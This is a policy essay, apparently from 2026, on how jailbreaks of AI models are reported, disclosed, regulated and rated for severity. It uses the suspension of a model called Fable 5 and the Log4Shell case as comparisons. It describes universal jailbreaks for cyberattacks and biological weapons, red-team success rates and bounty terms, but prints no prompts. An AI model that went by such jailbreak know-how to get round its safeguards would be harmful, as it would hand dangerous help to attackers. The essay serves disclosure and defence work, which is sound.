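The government's better argument concerned the underlying model. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none was more capable than Mythos. On this view, a gap in Fable 5's safeguards is worrying because of what else people might use it to make the model do, even though weaker models can do the tasks in Amazon's report. This fear is reasonable, but it applies to every jailbreak of Fable 5, however small, and would be a reason never to release such a model to the public.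 According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials did want guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build.

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that this was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

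It is harder to establish whether Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak. CNAS says only that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained only a demand to remove Fable 5 within 90 minutes, with no details, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The company clearly declined to withdraw the model voluntarily, since Fable 5 stayed online until the order arrived. Anthropic could hardly have fixed the jailbreak that afternoon, because it would have had to train and test a new classifier. Its real choice was whether to suspend the model while it investigated. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have been enough to avoid the export controls.

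Anthropic might have had more than the 90 minutes to work on the problem. If Amazon contacted the company before Jassy spoke to Bessent, as Herrera and Nolan's account implies, Anthropic could have started a day or more before the government called. Without the date of Amazon's first message, we cannot tell whether Anthropic was slow.

The jailbreak may have been only part of the government's reason for acting. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported, citing unnamed sources, a suspicion that a group linked to China was involved. As Nolan (2026) describes the report in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* the model, officials suspected the group had already used the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware instead describes a suspicion about access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had.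 Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

The NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic had expanded the list of organisations with access to Mythos, and officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. The administration and Anthropic were already in court over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between the order and this dispute, but Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

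Most cybersecurity experts who spoke publicly supported Anthropic. Their open letter is weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests because, as Moussouris acknowledges, her colleagues had not read Amazon's report and were defending the general usefulness of such models for security work. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also concluded that the capabilities in the report were not cutting-edge, though it relied partly on Anthropic's tests.

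Anthropic is still the only source for several important claims, including the results of the comparison tests, that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, and that the new classifier blocked it more than 99% of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, one part of the department thought highly of safeguards that another part had considered inadequate. But this account of CAISI's judgement also comes from Anthropic, which did not say in its announcement that CAISI had repeated the comparison tests. Lutnick confirmed in his own post, quoted by CyberScoop, that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but he did not say how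 serious the original jailbreak had been.

### The two cases compared

Neither Apache nor CISA could make most organisations replace their copies of Log4j. In June 2026 the government needed to send only one letter to have Claude Fable 5 suspended, because a single company could switch off access for every user.

The drawback of this control was that Fable 5's users could not decide for themselves whether the risk was acceptable. The Log4j maintainers could not have taken that decision away from users, because an organisation with a vulnerable copy could keep it running behind a firewall while it waited for a patch. Those who lost access to Mythos 5 included defenders using it to find flaws in important software, and Nextgov reports that the NSA was among them.

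The times to a fix in the table measure different things because Log4j received a patch, while Fable 5 received only a compensating measure. Tom's Hardware points out in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* that Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

| | Log4Shell (2021) | Claude Fable 5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who found it | Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba | Researchers at Amazon; officials say other companies found it too |
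| Who heard first | Apache, by private email on November 24 | Probably Anthropic, on an unknown date; the US government heard by June 11 |
| Time to fix | About 15 days to the first patch; further fixes followed until December 28 | At most 19 days from the government's first warning to the announcement of a new classifier |
| Who had to act | Apache, companies that sold products containing Log4j, and every organisation running a vulnerable copy | Anthropic, with government approval needed to restore access |
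| What users lost | Working time, including 33,000 hours at one US department, and the use of some systems while they were offline | Fable 5 from June 12 to July 1, and Mythos 5 for at least two weeks |
| Evidence of exploitation | Widespread attacks after disclosure, including ransomware; no known significant attack on critical infrastructure | No public evidence; unnamed sources reported an unproven suspicion about a group linked to China |

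## Reporting a jailbreak and deciding who else is told

Chen Zhaojun needed to tell only one project about Log4Shell, and its maintainers could write the fix themselves. Someone who finds a jailbreak may need to tell several companies. For example, a biologist might discover that one passage of text gets Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to answer questions they should refuse, about both computer attacks and dangerous viruses. The passage might also work on an open-weight model she has downloaded. She would want the developers to act before someone else finds it, and she would want to be free to tell the public afterwards, but few developers offer terms that allow both.

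### Where the finder can send her report

Anthropic will accept a report of the part about computer attacks from anyone. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of the model on HackerOne, a platform for receiving security reports. The terms are unusually open, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). The biologist would not be paid, but she would not have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). She could publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and she could report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

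The part about viruses falls under a much more restrictive programme. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered selected researchers up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An invite-only successor replaced it in May 2025. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that bar participants from discussing any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent.

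Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. The government had suspended Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak, so Anthropic needed to show that it could credibly handle reports of them. This is plausible, but the subject matter could also explain some of the difference. A biology jailbreak may produce text that is dangerous in itself, and Anthropic has good reason to stop people from circulating that text. Once Anthropic has fixed the jailbreak, though, this doesn't justify preventing a researcher from mentioning that it existed.

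OpenAI divides reports differently, handling jailbreaks separately from other safety problems. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems such as hijacked AI agents, but excluded jailbreaks and referred researchers to occasional private campaigns. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its private biology campaign into an ongoing programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Researchers must apply and sign an NDA. The previous round, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026), required a winning prompt to get answers to all five biology questions from a new chat without setting off moderation. That round's NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

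For comparison, OpenAI pays base rewards of up to $30,000 for most critical software flaws in its main products and up to $172,000, with bonuses, for exceptional ones, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). A finder whom OpenAI has accepted in advance can therefore earn more for a universal biology jailbreak than for an ordinary critical bug. OpenAI has no equivalent programme for the biologist's cyber findings.

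Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. They found only in-product feedback at Google and an email address at SpaceXAI for reporting jailbreaks.

### What happens to a report that fits no programme

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's address. He included screenshots with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. He and Adam Gleave also tried Google's feedback tools. Users can mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint about it, but neither option has a place to explain the method that produced the answer. Google does not acknowledge the unsafe rating, and it warns people who use the legal form that it may take no action.

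These accounts come from two people with a stake in the matter. Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But even Gleave, whose contacts should make reporting easier for him than for most people, finds that developers dispute the severity of what he reports and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

They overstate the problem in writing that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a weapons-related jailbreak. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes adversarial testing of models but invites reports of jailbreaks by email. The May 2026 terms of Anthropic's security bounty make the same exception but give a different address. The biologist could therefore write to Anthropic without joining a bounty programme. She could not be sure that the right team would read her message,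 and it is unclear whether Anthropic's promise to acknowledge security reports within three business days would apply to it.

Two surveys suggest that these gaps are common. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Three of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them, compared with nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction, in which an attacker copies a company's model. Companies seem more willing to accept reports of attacks on their own property than of attacks that harm others. The sample ends in August 2025, before Anthropic opened its cyber programme.

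In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems, including those of developers, incident databases and public agencies. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. On most, the only detail identifying the AI system was the model's name. To reproduce a problem, a developer also needs to know the version and whether the person used the company's website, its programming interface or another company's product.

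Some of the nine systems that allow public disclosure, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's security programmes, exclude jailbreaks from their scope, so their disclosure terms do not help the biologist.

### Google's case for excluding jailbreaks

Google has defended its position by saying that a disclosure programme does not suit jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Piao and colleagues found two more reasons in Google's policy: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

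Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after the developer has seen a few examples. Anthropic's response to the Amazon report supports them, since within weeks the company had trained a classifier to block the technique. Google is still right that no such update makes a model immune to the next jailbreak. But software companies accept reports of individual bugs without expecting to eliminate all bugs, and AI developers can do the same with jailbreaks.

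The argument about the user's own session is weaker. It comes from ordinary web security, where a flaw that lets people attack only themselves is usually harmless. But a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon in their own session endangers other people. The argument does work when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, and Google could exclude such cases while accepting reports of universal jailbreaks in dangerous subjects.

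Developers may also stay silent to limit their legal liability. Legal scholars cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave have warned that a company may avoid documenting its product's risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. A developer that never acknowledges a report has less to explain in court. This incentive is real, but nobody has shown that it explains why any particular report went unanswered, and having too few staff to handle reports would produce the same silence.

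### What an NDA costs the finder

If the biologist wants to be paid for her virus findings, she will probably have to sign an NDA. The developers have some reason to ask for one, because a participant who published a working jailbreak before the fix would give it to attackers. But an ordinary software embargo has an end date, and the finder can still tell other affected companies privately. An NDA without an end date also applies after the fix, when secrecy mainly protects the developer's reputation.

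People who find jailbreaks currently have to choose between payment and the freedom to publish, and some capable people refuse these terms. After OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 biology bounty, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News complained that the NDA would silence participants and leave them without recourse if OpenAI rejected their submissions. One wrote that the work was in their area of interest but that the NDA was a lot to ask. These comments don't show how many researchers stayed away. Still, Anthropic has warned that a researcher without a legitimate, well-paid channel might sell a jailbreak on the black market, and its own open cyber programme pays nothing.

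Companies can loosen confidentiality terms. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive use of its Mythos models, asked for confidentiality when they joined, partly because they feared becoming targets. In May 2026 Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share security findings with other companies, regulators, open-source developers, the press and the public, subject to responsible-disclosure norms, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Those findings concerned software flaws, but the same approach could work for jailbreaks.

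Refusing the NDA leaves the biologist with less legal protection. Testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's usage policy. Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the disclosure rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that did not. But Anthropic's promise covers only research that complies with a policy that excludes adversarial testing of models, and Anthropic alone decides whether the researcher acted in good faith. Its invitation to email jailbreaks suggests that it would not sue someone for doing so, but an explicit written promise would give researchers more protection.

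If a jailbreak makes an image generator produce sexual images of children, keeping a copy to show the developer may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warned people about this risk. Their own form asks about such material at the start and, if the report involves it, directs the person to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

### Whether an embargo makes sense for a jailbreak

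Apache decided against an embargo on Log4Shell, but the case for secrecy is stronger for a hosted model. Organisations that learned about Log4Shell early could have filtered their traffic or disconnected a server. People who use Claude through Anthropic's website have no equivalent defence against a stranger who jailbreaks it. Publishing a jailbreak early would therefore do little for them, while an attacker would only need to copy the text.

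The main weakness of an embargo is that someone else may find the jailbreak in the meantime. Research that Gleave took part in found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. When jailbreaks are that plentiful, keeping one secret does not keep attackers out for long. The draft severity scale that Anthropic published in July gives a technique the lowest score for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That score seems too low for a technique that someone else could work out in an afternoon.

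Secrecy also removes pressure on the developer. A company that controls both the fix and the publication date can delay the fix without embarrassment, and customers and governments cannot learn how often its safeguards fail. A publication deadline solves much of this problem. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, treats universal jailbreaks like conventional security flaws. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both agree to wait longer and the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the problem. It may skip the private warning for developers that offer no safe harbour or have a record of retaliating against researchers.

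Anthropic accepts the principle of a deadline when it finds flaws in other people's software. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy, it aims to share details with defenders after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, allowing for earlier release of a patch. Its weapons programme gives no comparable date to people who find jailbreaks.

Researchers can disclose a jailbreak at the deadline without publishing everything. Patching a software bug stops the old attack on updated copies, but a slightly reworded jailbreak may still get past a retrained classifier, so the original text remains useful to attackers after the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs should keep covering full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or an agreed period has passed. This is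 the most sensible of the available proposals, because researchers can tell the public what it needs to know (that a jailbreak existed, which models it affected and how long the fix took) without releasing the text.

The plan works less well for the biologist's open-weight model. Its developer cannot change the copies people already have, so the biologist could wait forever for a fix. Transluce reserves the right to withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially for open-weight models and other systems that nobody could feasibly patch. The biologist could do the same and publish only a warning that the model's safeguards are unreliable.

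### Telling the other developers

Anthropic asks people who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately. For the biologist this means at least five reports, each in a different format. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Many finders do not make the effort, and Longpre and Appel write that researchers often tell only one of the affected developers.

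The developer that receives the report is unlikely to pass it on to other developers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both. An NDA may also keep the biologist from telling the others herself, because existing agreements do not clearly permit participants to take a jailbreak to a second company. She should therefore settle her right to do so before she signs one.

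*FLARE-AI* is meant to spare her the repetition. She would fill in one form, with six required fields and up to 30 in total, and choose which developers, agencies and databases should receive it. She could stay anonymous, and the system can produce a report without storing it. But it was still a demonstration when it was released in July 2026, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports, according to Zhu and colleagues. For now, she would have to download the report and send most copies herself.

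Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse whose staff would check each jailbreak, grade its severity, alert all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and enforce a limited embargo. The staff would then help the finder publish, pay her from a fund that the developers finance, and release statistics on how long each company took to fix its models. The proposal is based on CERT/CC's work on software flaws. Its greatest advantage is that no developer could suppress a report, because others would know about it.

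A clearinghouse's collection of working jailbreaks, many of them unfixed, would also be an obvious target for thieves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger and avoid it by not keeping reports centrally, but an organisation that keeps no reports cannot check them or publish statistics about them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also have the clearinghouse verify submitters' identities, which would discourage people who want to stay anonymous. A sensible compromise would be to store the jailbreak method and the model's dangerous answers separately, and delete the answers once an expert had assessed them.

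Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Chen told only Apache about Log4Shell, and news of it still leaked before the release, though the public code change may have revealed it. Fixing a jailbreak involves no public code change, but five companies' safety teams include far more people than one project's volunteers. Telling only one company, however, leaves the other four exposed to a jailbreak that it already knows about. If the technique is easy to rediscover, telling all five is clearly better.

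The largest developers already have a private agreement that lets them share information about jailbreaks and defences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, brokered it. Companies may be more candid with a small group bound by confidentiality than with an outside body, and they can exchange the examples they need to train classifiers. But outsiders cannot tell how much the members use the agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish that information. The agreement also doesn't help developers that have not joined, or give the biologist a way to confirm that anyone received her report.

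### Telling governments early

A government may be able to do things that a developer cannot, such as compare the jailbreak with intelligence about real attacks, warn hospitals or power companies, and test whether the fix works. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the resulting safeguards so that officials could test them independently. If the biologist reports her jailbreak to Anthropic, the government may therefore hear of it without her contacting officials herself.

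The dispute also showed the danger of early notice to governments, because the government restricted Fable 5 before anyone had settled how serious the jailbreak was. A researcher who expects her report to take a product away from everyone who uses it may hesitate to send it, and a developer may become slower to classify a jailbreak as significant. Early notice would be safer if governments first committed to a procedure for assessing reports.

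Since September 2021, Chinese law has required companies that supply network products to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The rules encourage, but do not require, outside researchers to inform the ministry. They forbid sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's supplier.

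As written, those rules allowed Chen to email Apache. But in December 2021 Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not reported Log4Shell promptly. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not confirm the reason for any sanction. If the press reports are right, the ministry expected more of Alibaba than the rules required of someone who finds a flaw in another organisation's product.

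The Board worried that early reporting could give the Chinese government time to exploit flaws before anyone could fix them. A report on Log4Shell within two days would have reached the ministry about two weeks before Apache's first patch. The Board found no evidence that the Chinese government exploited Log4Shell in that period. This is only limited reassurance about the policy, because Chen had gone to Apache first and the Board did not establish that the ministry knew about the flaw early enough to exploit it.

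The case is therefore better evidence about the people and companies that find flaws than about governments. Whatever the ministry's motive, other Chinese companies could read the reports and conclude that telling a foreign developer first was risky. A Chinese researcher who jailbreaks an American model could face the same pressure, although it is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw under the 2021 rules. A state gains little from learning how to jailbreak a model if it already has privileged access to it, but could gain a great deal if it doesn't. That is a good reason to tell the developer first and governments only once work on a fix has begun, unless someone is already using the jailbreak to cause harm.

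### What the law requires

In Europe and California, legal reporting duties mostly begin when someone has suffered harm. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious damage to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A jailbreak that a researcher has only tested would not qualify. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

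The EU's voluntary code of practice turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines. A signatory must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta refused. The biologist's jailbreak would not trigger any of these deadlines. It could still oblige a signatory to revise the risk report it files with the AI Office, if the jailbreak seriously undermined the company's argument that the model's risks were acceptable.

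California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from stolen weights or loss of control over a model. Even if no one is injured, a developer must also report a model that deceives it to evade its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A jailbreak does not meet that description, because the deception is by a person against the model.

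The US executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a clearinghouse through which government agencies handle cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic presents its participation and its promise to report significant jailbreaks as its own commitments, which suggests that the order requires neither. The clearinghouse could be useful if a jailbroken model found a new flaw in someone's software, since that flaw would be a conventional vulnerability whether or not the jailbreak counted as one.

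| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Does a jailbreak without harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | No |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, for companies that have signed | Two to 15 days for the first report | No, but it may require a revised risk report |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No |
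| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Apparently nothing about jailbreaks; Anthropic has promised to report significant ones | None that Anthropic mentions | Apparently not |
| China's 2021 rules | Flaws in the company's own network products | Two days | Unclear |

Setting the threshold at harm makes sense because developers of popular models learn of many trivial jailbreaks, and an agency that received all of them would struggle to notice a serious one. But a universal jailbreak for biological weapons is most worth reporting before anyone has used it, and the European and Californian incident deadlines start only afterwards. A narrower duty could cover confirmed universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous subjects. Without such a duty, a developer that answers the biologist's email with only an automated reply has probably not broken any incident-reporting rules in Europe or California.

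## Judging how serious a jailbreak is

A law that required developers to report serious jailbreaks would have to define "serious". Officials and Anthropic had no agreed definition in June 2026, which is partly why they could not settle how much Amazon's findings mattered. Software security has a common severity scale, CVSS, on which Log4Shell scored the maximum of 10.0, but only draft scales exist for jailbreaks.

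### Why Log4Shell scored 10

CVSS analysts rate how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage follows. Log4Shell got the worst rating on every count. An attacker could exploit it over the internet, with no unusual conditions, no account on the target system and no mistake by a user. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, a successful attacker gained almost total control of the affected program or device. The attacker could therefore read data, alter it or shut the system down. The damage could also spread beyond the program that contained Log4j. If it couldn't, the flaw would have scored 9.8 rather than 10.

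The popularity of Log4j did not affect the score, and the same flaw in a library with 50 users would also have scored 10. IBM cites an estimate that 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable, although Apache distrusts any such figure.

A jailbreak of a hosted model can be just as easy to exploit as Log4Shell. The attacker works over the internet, usually needs only an ordinary account, and does not have to trick anyone else. But the jailbreak normally leaves the developer's servers undamaged, and the harm falls on whoever the attacker targets using the model's answers. Under the CVSS formula, a flaw that causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability scores zero, however easy it is to exploit. A universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons could therefore score zero. An analyst might count the bypassed safeguard as a small loss of integrity, but the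 score would still not reflect the harm the weapons could cause.

CVSS also does not account for what attackers can already do. If a server has two separate flaws that each give an attacker full control, both can score 10. Alternatives matter a great deal when judging a jailbreak, because an attacker who cannot get an answer from one model can ask another.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Developers need a way to rank jailbreaks because they cannot eliminate them. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks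 that help with cyberattacks.

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt wording that gets a model to write working attacks on several kinds of website. A rater would start with capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, such as vulnerability scanners, public collections of attack code and other AI models. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score is lower if only some of the attacks work and it takes an expert to tell which. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the rater scores it zero, classifies it as informational and stops there.

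Otherwise the rater scores three more axes. Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability gets a zero. Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. A jailbreak scores high if it succeeds on the first or second try and low if it needs skilled prompting and many retries. Only skill with language models counts here, since capability gain already covers hacking skill. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the discoverability scale as running from specialist work and confidential reporting, through standard testing effort, to techniques that are already public.

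The rater adds the scores, and the total determines one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). In Anthropic's examples, a public prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks is critical, and a database attack copied from common tutorials is informational.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding up the axis scores suits such a scale if each point also multiplies the danger. For example, if each point tripled it, an extra point on each of two axes would make a jailbreak nine times as dangerous. But a zero on this kind of scale means the smallest amount rather than none. Without the rule that zero capability gain ends the scoring, a widely known, easy-to-use jailbreak that gave attackers no new capability could still get a high total.

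The total is a floor. Raters may raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak has produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.
- No fix is likely soon, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability of the model.
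- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with other unfixed problems.

Anthropic wants to use the levels to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe class, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Its example of this class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. None of the four axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak, so a rater would have to account for that through the discretionary increase.

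Anthropic found that weaker models could match the results of the jailbreak that led to the suspension of Fable 5. If so, the jailbreak would probably be a CJS-0. But that rating would cover only the results Amazon's researchers got from known and planted flaws. To judge the technique itself, a rater has to try it on tasks that weaker models cannot do.

### How CNAS's axes differ

A week before Anthropic's draft, CNAS proposed that the US government judge jailbreaks on four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. These overlap with Anthropic's axes but do not match them exactly.

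| What the rater judges | Anthropic's CJS draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain over existing tools | Unlocks: how dangerous the content is, and whether it was otherwise out of reach |
| Range of requests | Breadth, within computer attacks | Universality: one prompt, many in one subject, or many across several subjects |
| Length of task | No separate axis | Depth: a single exchange, a longer conversation, or long work as an agent |
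| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| Who can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion: from one expert team to anyone who can read a published prompt |
| Result | A total and one of five levels | A judgement, with no formula |
| Who judges | Nobody specified; in practice, often the developer | CAISI and the NSA |

Depth, or how long a jailbreak keeps working during a task, is the most useful addition. A serious computer attack takes many steps, so a jailbreak that works for one answer before the safeguards block it is much less useful to an attacker than one that holds while the model works for hours. Anthropic's breadth axis reflects this a little, because a technique that works on many tasks is more likely to cover every step of an attack. Depth can also change quickly, which can soon make an early assessment out of date. According to CNAS,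 Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agentic tasks within days.

The biologist's jailbreak from the previous section, which works for both computer attacks and viruses, would get CNAS's highest rating for universality. On the CJS scale, a rater could score only the part about computer attacks. Her jailbreak works on several companies' models, but neither proposal has an axis for the number of developers affected. An older score from 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, does. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the share of tested companies whose models are vulnerable makes up 25% of a score out of 10, and the share of tested models that are vulnerable makes up another 15%. If five companies were tested, a technique that worked on all of them would earn 2.5 points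 for the company share, and one that worked on a single company would earn 0.5. The rest of the score depends on how well the technique adapts to different subjects and how dangerous the answers are.

CNAS does not explain how to combine the four axes, which is the main weakness of its proposal. It recommends stronger responses to higher risks, ranging from patching the jailbreak to limiting access to people with verified identities or cutting off the public entirely. But two officials could agree on all four axes and still disagree about whether to take a model offline, which was the decision at issue in June. CNAS's assessment process is better than its scale. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce the jailbreak, try variants and test it on other companies' models before rating it, so they would rely less on what the finder happened to demonstrate.

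### Scoring the discovery of Log4Shell

Anthropic illustrates its scale with hypothetical cases about Log4Shell. In two of them, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and gets it to find the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is serious. In a third, someone gets a present-day model to do the same. The level falls to CJS-0 only because the alternatives have improved: every scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero.

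The example also shows why raters need discretion. If the technique led the model to Log4Shell and nothing else, it would score zero for breadth, lowering its total score. But in early December 2021, Log4Shell was a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, which almost exactly matches Anthropic's description of a result that justifies a higher level.

Anthropic's assumption would have held for only the first few days of that month. People were sharing a working exploit by December 9, so by the middle of the month a jailbroken model that found Log4Shell would have given attackers almost nothing new. The jailbreak's CJS level would have fallen sharply just as real attacks were surging. Log4Shell's CVSS score is still 10.0 because CVSS measures the flaw itself, while the CJS scale measures what the model adds.

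### Lower scores, higher risk

Capability gain is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first. Blocking answers that any free model will give is probably a waste of an engineer's time, and it can also hurt defenders. Anthropic argues that if many available models can find a vulnerability, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too.

Over time, though, falling scores can hide a growing danger. In September 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can build complete cyberattacks without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but CAISI also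 assessed GLM-5.3 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

A jailbreak that got Fable 5 to build the same attacks might have been rated CJS-3 in July and CJS-0 in October, even though Anthropic had done nothing to lower the score and attackers had more help than before. An official who watched only the scores would wrongly conclude that the situation was improving.

Under this approach, the least careful developer can set the baseline for everyone else. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), written for the data company Scale AI, tested models with 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer to 44% of them, while every leading closed model did so for less than 16% and the best two for less than 1%. FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)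 that it broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but not those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear whether a rater should count a rival model that anyone can jailbreak for $300 as an available tool. If so, one company's weak safeguards would make jailbreaks of its competitors' models look less serious.

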